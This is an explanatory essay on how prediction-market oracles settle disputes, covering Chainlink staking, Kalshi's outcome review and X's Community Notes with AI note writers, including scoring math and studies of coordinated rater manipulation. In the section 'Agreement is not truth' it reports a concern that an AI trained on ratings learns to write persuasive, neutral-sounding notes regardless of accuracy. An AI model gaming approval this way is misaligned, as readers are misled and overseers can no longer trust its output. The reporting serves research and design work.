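The deposits go to the node that raised the alert, which leaves nothing for users who lost money, so Chainlink suggests that they buy insurance. Liu and colleagues instead use the stake to compensate users, and assume that somebody will escalate. That assumption is reasonable in a prediction market, where the losing traders have the most to gain from a review, although small holders may each wait for someone else to post the bond.

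Chainlink assumed that its second tier would be "an incorruptible, maximally reliable source of truth". It suggested that one way to approximate this was a committee of the longest-serving and most reliable nodes, named publicly in advance. These nodes would be well paid, could consult extra sources and experts, and would have future income to protect. But the nodes under review would choose the committee, so they could pick lenient judges.

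The committee would also not penalise a node that could prove it had passed on exactly what an approved website sent. This is fair to the node but does not correct a wrong answer. If someone did heat the sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, the nodes could have reported the false peak without penalty.

Chainlink's working system is much simpler. The first version, from December 2022, let stakers raise an alert when a price feed had gone more than three hours without a report, which a program can check without a judge. According to Chainlink, an upgrade in November 2023 added penalties for node operators. Everstake's *Chainlink Staking 2026* (2026) gives the penalty for each valid alert on one price feed as 700 LINK, Chainlink's token, and the reward for raising the alert as 7,000 LINK. The committee for judging false reports does not appear to be in use.

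### Settlement by Kalshi's staff

Kalshi's own staff decide the outcome. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that they apply the contract's rules to data from a named source, which can take from one hour to more than twelve. Shepstone's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (2026) reports that traders can ask Kalshi to settle a market but have no formal way to dispute the answer.

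Kalshi has a second tier, the Outcome Review Committee. Under Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook, the committee has three members, at least two of them independent directors. Only Kalshi can start a review, and only before the market pays out. The committee has 24 hours to decide, and its decision is final. Members may not vote on a matter in which they have an interest, a stricter rule than UMA's voters face. However, the rule on outcome reviews does not require published reasons, and the rulebook lets a Kalshi affiliate trade on the exchange if it operates separately and has no access to confidential information.

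Shepstone lists several cases where this process failed. In January 2026, Kalshi misjudged markets on how many games American football teams would win. Traders who had correctly bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games got their money back but no winnings. Kalshi paid them in full after a writer's coverage drew more than a million views. On UMA, a trader could have challenged the answer with a $750 bond. But a list of failures doesn't give an error rate, so it doesn't show whether Kalshi's staff are more accurate than UMA's voters.

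In February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced on stage during the Super Bowl halftime show and appeared to mouth the lyrics. Kalshi found it unclear whether this counted as performing, and paid the last traded prices, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket paid $1 for Yes. Splitting the money as Kalshi did would suit the rain market too, and nobody would have to penalise voters over a debatable answer. But traders can move the last price, so an average over a longer period would be safer.

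Kalshi also writes the rules, and can change them while people hold bets. In October 2025, it amended contracts it had already certified, through its *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts*. In March 2026, after a backlash over a $21.7 million market related to Iran, Kalshi added a general rule for contracts about a person who dies. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that these contracts settle at the last price before the death, and that the committee can set a fair value if necessary.

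### Choosing the reviewer

A market operator such as Polymarket could act as the reviewer in Liu and colleagues' protocol. It is easy to find, can decide quickly and may have its own money to compensate traders. It would do well enough at correcting a plain factual error, such as voters denying that a downpour had happened, but it would be a poor judge of disputes about rules it had written. In the Strategy market, Polymarket as the reviewer could have taken the stake of any voters who rejected its own clarification.

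A court is much harder to bribe, gives reasons and allows appeals. But a case can take months or years, and the voters' stake would have to stay locked throughout. The court might also struggle to identify anonymous voters. A professional arbitrator named in the market's terms would be quicker, and traders could check who the arbitrator was before they bet.

If token holders elected the panel, the nine wallets that have cast about half of UMA's votes could largely choose their own judges. A better design would appoint a larger pool of judges for fixed terms, before anyone knows which disputes will arise, and bar them from betting. A random draw could then pick the panel for each case. Only pool members could judge, but anyone could still challenge a ruling by posting a bond.

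A stronger language model could do the final review cheaply and at any time, and it would have no bets on the outcome. But if the best model that Wen and colleagues tested had penalised voters whenever it disagreed with UMA, the winning side would have lost its stake in about one dispute in ten, perhaps wrongly. Newer models can still make the same mistakes as voters, and attackers can test their attacks beforehand on a published model. A model could sort appeals and collect evidence, while people approved any penalty.

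The final reviewer should publish the reasons for a decision. If the reviewer has to explain why a rain gauge outside Paris does not count, voters will know what to expect in the next rain market. Traders, including those with no say in the decision, can also check whether the reasoning changes when different people have money at stake.

Voters who face a large penalty should also be able to appeal. If the appeal body could only cancel penalties, anyone who wanted to take honest voters' stake would have to corrupt both the final review and the appeal body, whereas the power to impose penalties would make the appeal body another target for attackers. Dishonest voters would get a second chance to escape a penalty, but that seems acceptable for stakes of this size, as long as the stake stays locked until the appeal ends.

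Courts and regulators can still overrule the final reviewer, and they may disagree with each other. In July 2026, a Michigan court ordered Kalshi to unwind some residents' sports trades. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, then suspended Kalshi's emergency rule for liquidating such trades and told it to honour them (*Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC*, 2026). But Kalshi had already unwound the trades, and it told the judge it had no way to reinstate them, according to Law360's *Kalshi Unwound Mich. Trades Before CFTC Order, Court Told*. A smart contract that had already paid out would be in much the same position.

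## Requiring agreement between reviewers who usually disagree

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, volunteers write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under a post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The system has no final judge and requires no tokens or bonds from its reviewers. It started in 2021 and has accepted notes from AI programs since September 2025. As in a layered oracle, a machine's answer takes effect only after open human review, though no payment depends on the result.

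In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue for this arrangement, in which people and AI both write notes but only people rate them. They say the public trusts a note because of who judged it, regardless of who drafted it. Three of them work on Community Notes at X.

### From a flagged post to a published note

Human contributors can write a note on any post, but AI writers must choose from lists that X compiles from posts where users have requested a note or questioned a claim. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who belong to the X team that runs Community Notes, describe the rest of the process in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

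Anyone who has an X account with a verified email address and phone number can enrol a program, unless the account already contributes notes. The program first submits practice notes, and X checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. A small model also predicts whether readers would find each note helpful, and a program with too many low scores fails. Of the 65 accounts that began this test, 32 later submitted notes for rating.

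A new AI writer may submit ten notes a day. The limit rises to 500 if the share of the writer's notes that X shows, minus the share that raters reject, reaches 20%. It falls to two if raters reject eight of the writer's last ten notes that received a verdict. Each note must fit in 280 characters and link to a source.

Contributors see that the note is labelled as AI-generated and rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The requirements for becoming a rater include having a phone number from a trusted carrier. A note usually needs about ten ratings before X can show it and about five before X can reject it. Until then, its status is "Needs More Ratings". The status can change until X locks it two weeks after the note is written.

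Since February 2026, X's own model, Grok, has also drafted notes that contributors improve through ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

### How the score works

X counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. Its main model then predicts the rating that person *u* gives to note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

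Here *μ* is the general average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and *i*ₙ is the note's own term. The rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, and the note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ, are positions on a scale learned from past ratings. On X, negative values roughly correspond to the political left and positive values to the right. If *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. The model uses the values that best fit all the ratings. X shows a note only if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

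Suppose every left-leaning rater is at −1, every right-leaning rater is at +1, *μ* is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 95 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 1 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| Total | 96 of 110 (87%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | −0.425 | −0.05 |
| Note's own term, *i*ₙ | 0.325 | 0.55 |
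| Result | Not shown | Shown |

For Note A, the left's average rating of 0.95 gives 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0.95, and the right's average of 0.10 gives 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.10. Adding the two equations cancels the viewpoint term, *f*ₙ, and gives *i*ₙ = 0.325. Each side's average counts equally, even though ten times as many people on the left rated the note.

The real model also penalises large values, so that a handful of ratings cannot push a note past the threshold. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works as if each note began with about nine ratings that add nothing to its score. With *k* real ratings, the note's term is multiplied by *k*/(*k* + 9). Note B's term falls to about 0.45, which is still high enough for X to show the note. With half as many ratings in the same proportions, it would fall to 0.38, and X would not show the note. A note with only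 ten ratings needs almost unanimous support.

### What a group of accounts can do

Suppose someone buys 1,000 more left-leaning accounts, and 95% of them rate Note A as helpful. The note now has 1,046 helpful ratings out of 1,110, but its own term before the penalty is still 0.325. Even unanimous support from the left could raise it only to 0.35. In a token-weighted vote, by contrast, every extra token adds weight.

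Coordinated accounts can still do harm, mostly by blocking notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings and found that a hostile minority of 5% to 20% could suppress the helpful notes it targeted. When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, none appeared. The hostile raters had shifted the consensus so far that the filter for unreliable raters no longer detected them.

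Promoting a bad note is harder than suppressing one. In Laprevotte's offline tests of the existing rule, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could promote only 4.0%. But Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming Consensus* that, before X added defences, coordinated accounts could fake agreement on some notes with few resources. X now also calculates a score from the ratings it solicited from contributors, and holds a note back if that score differs too much from the ordinary one.

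Laprevotte proposes showing a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already shown. Under this rule, one account could suppress only 5.6% of the notes it targeted, but five accounts could promote 17.7% of theirs. Gensyn's overturn threshold involves a similar trade-off between two kinds of attack.

### What AI writers have added

The number of AI notes grew quickly. Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes shown publicly each day in the feature's early months. By May 2026, Indicator was reporting that eight bots wrote half of them. Miller and colleagues found that X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived.

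Two studies compare AI notes with human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, covers all 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

| Study | Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
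|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | Shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street Institute | Shown, of those with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| R Street Institute | Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Li and Bakker | Shown to the public | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Li and Bakker | Average score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

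The two studies seem to disagree about which notes do better, but they compared them under different conditions. AI writers work only on posts that users have already questioned, while people also write about obscure posts that few raters will see. The R Street Institute's 18.0% therefore partly reflects easier opportunities. Li and Bakker's test put the AI at a disadvantage, because on posts that had both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first and collected more ratings. When the same people rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better. Raters near the political centre preferred them most, and the advantage shrank towards both extremes, especially on the right.

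Neither study checked whether the notes were true. When raters in Li and Bakker's test were less than fully satisfied, they marked an average of 24.0% of AI notes and 22.6% of human notes as incorrect, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They marked AI notes as unnecessary more often than human notes (36.6% against 25.7%), typically because the AI had taken a joke literally. This weakness would matter less in an oracle, which receives a definite question. The test used GPT-5 mini, now an old model, to write the AI notes, so current models may well do better.

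### Too many notes for the raters

Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI could produce more notes than people could rate. The R Street Institute estimates that volunteers spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes in seven months, assuming 90 seconds per rating. They spent about 6,900 of those hours rating notes as unnecessary.

X's own AI writer limits the burden on human raters by discarding most of its drafts. In June 2026, it drafted notes in about 240,000 cases, submitted about 40,000 and got about 3,600 shown. Another model checks the early ratings and can delete a failing note after three. As a result, X's writer produced 52% of the notes shown that month while using 22% of all ratings. But human raters never saw five out of six of its drafts. Models that predict what people will like did most of the selecting, and they could remove a true but unpopular note without anyone voting against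 it.

DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% of notes still never get a verdict. This share has been fairly stable for three years, so AI writers have not obviously made the backlog worse in proportion. Some of these notes are short of raters. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the undecided notes from June had fewer than ten ratings. Laprevotte found that a third of the notes that failed only on their score would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. However, 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

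Other notes have plenty of ratings, but mainly from one side. More raters might not help, because the two sides may really disagree.

### Agreement is not truth

During the 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles, influencers claimed that officials were rigging the count, and X's owner, Elon Musk, helped spread the claim. The state governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it, and people and AI programs wrote notes correcting it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that none of the notes won enough agreement to appear. On a partisan subject, one side can prevent a well-supported fact from being shown by refusing to accept it.

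Truong and colleagues found that honest raters can produce the same result. With no hostile accounts, the simulated system failed to show more than 40% of helpful notes under all the realistic conditions they tried. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the notes it showed were unhelpful. These figures depend on how the researchers modelled raters and measure helpfulness rather than truth.

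Both sides can also agree on something false. Li and colleagues worry that an AI trained to earn high ratings will learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes whether or not they are accurate. X has since trained one of its note-writing models on what contributors found helpful. The model also searches for sources, and other models check its drafts, but the final test is still whether people like the note.

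### One company behind the crowd

In May, Indicator described the people running the leading bots as hobbyists and researchers. That autumn, X revealed that it ran most of them itself. In September 2026, six X accounts wrote more than 90% of AI notes and 55% of all notes shown to the public, according to DiResta.

Miller and colleagues stress that these accounts face the same entry test and quotas as everyone else's, but X can use its own models and search its own posts for free. DiResta, who runs a competing bot, would have to pay for both. X also decides which posts AI writers may see, who may rate and how the score works. The equivalent in an oracle would be the main proposer running the vote.

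The right to inspect is much stronger. X publishes its scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders can recalculate the scores. Researchers outside X used this material to find many of the faults described here.

### If the score settled payments

Suppose X's method had to settle the rain market. Everyone might accept a note reading "A gauge in Paris recorded 0.2 millimetres, and the airport recorded nothing", but it would not decide who gets the $1 million. Raters would have to judge the answer itself, and they would find it harder to agree.

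The model would also separate raters by politics rather than by their bets. A left-wing trader and a right-wing trader who both hold No shares have the same reason to report that a day was dry, and their agreement would look like a consensus across political lines. The model could not infer this interest from past ratings, since a person can bet on Yes in one market and No in the next. Requiring agreement between holders of Yes and No shares would not work either, because the losing side could refuse. The raters would have to be people with no bet, which is hard to enforce without identity checks.

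When reviewers fail to agree, X can leave a post without a Community Note, but an oracle contract eventually has to pay someone. If the AI's first answer stood by default, people who benefit from that answer would have a reason to block agreement, as they do when the threshold for overturning it is high. The contract should therefore hold the money until another tier has reviewed the answer.

A contract also could not safely pay at the first favourable score, because X recalculates the scores every hour from ratings across the whole system, and a note can lose its status after appearing. Waiting two weeks for the status to lock would cost the rain market's traders about $1,900 at 5% interest. Challengers would need the ratings immediately, because a 48-hour delay would be longer than the two-hour challenge window.

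Attackers would also have far more to gain. Submitting a false rating on X takes little more than a phone number and some time, and raters have no stake to lose. Drawing raters at random, as Kleros draws its jurors, would help more than adding accounts or raising the threshold. Paying a flat fee would help attract enough raters without rewarding them for guessing the majority's view.

The method seems better suited to choosing evidence than to awarding money. A note about the city gauge, approved by raters who usually disagree, would be more useful to UMA's voters than the unchecked summary of comments they see now. If someone suppressed the note, the voters could still find the gauge themselves.
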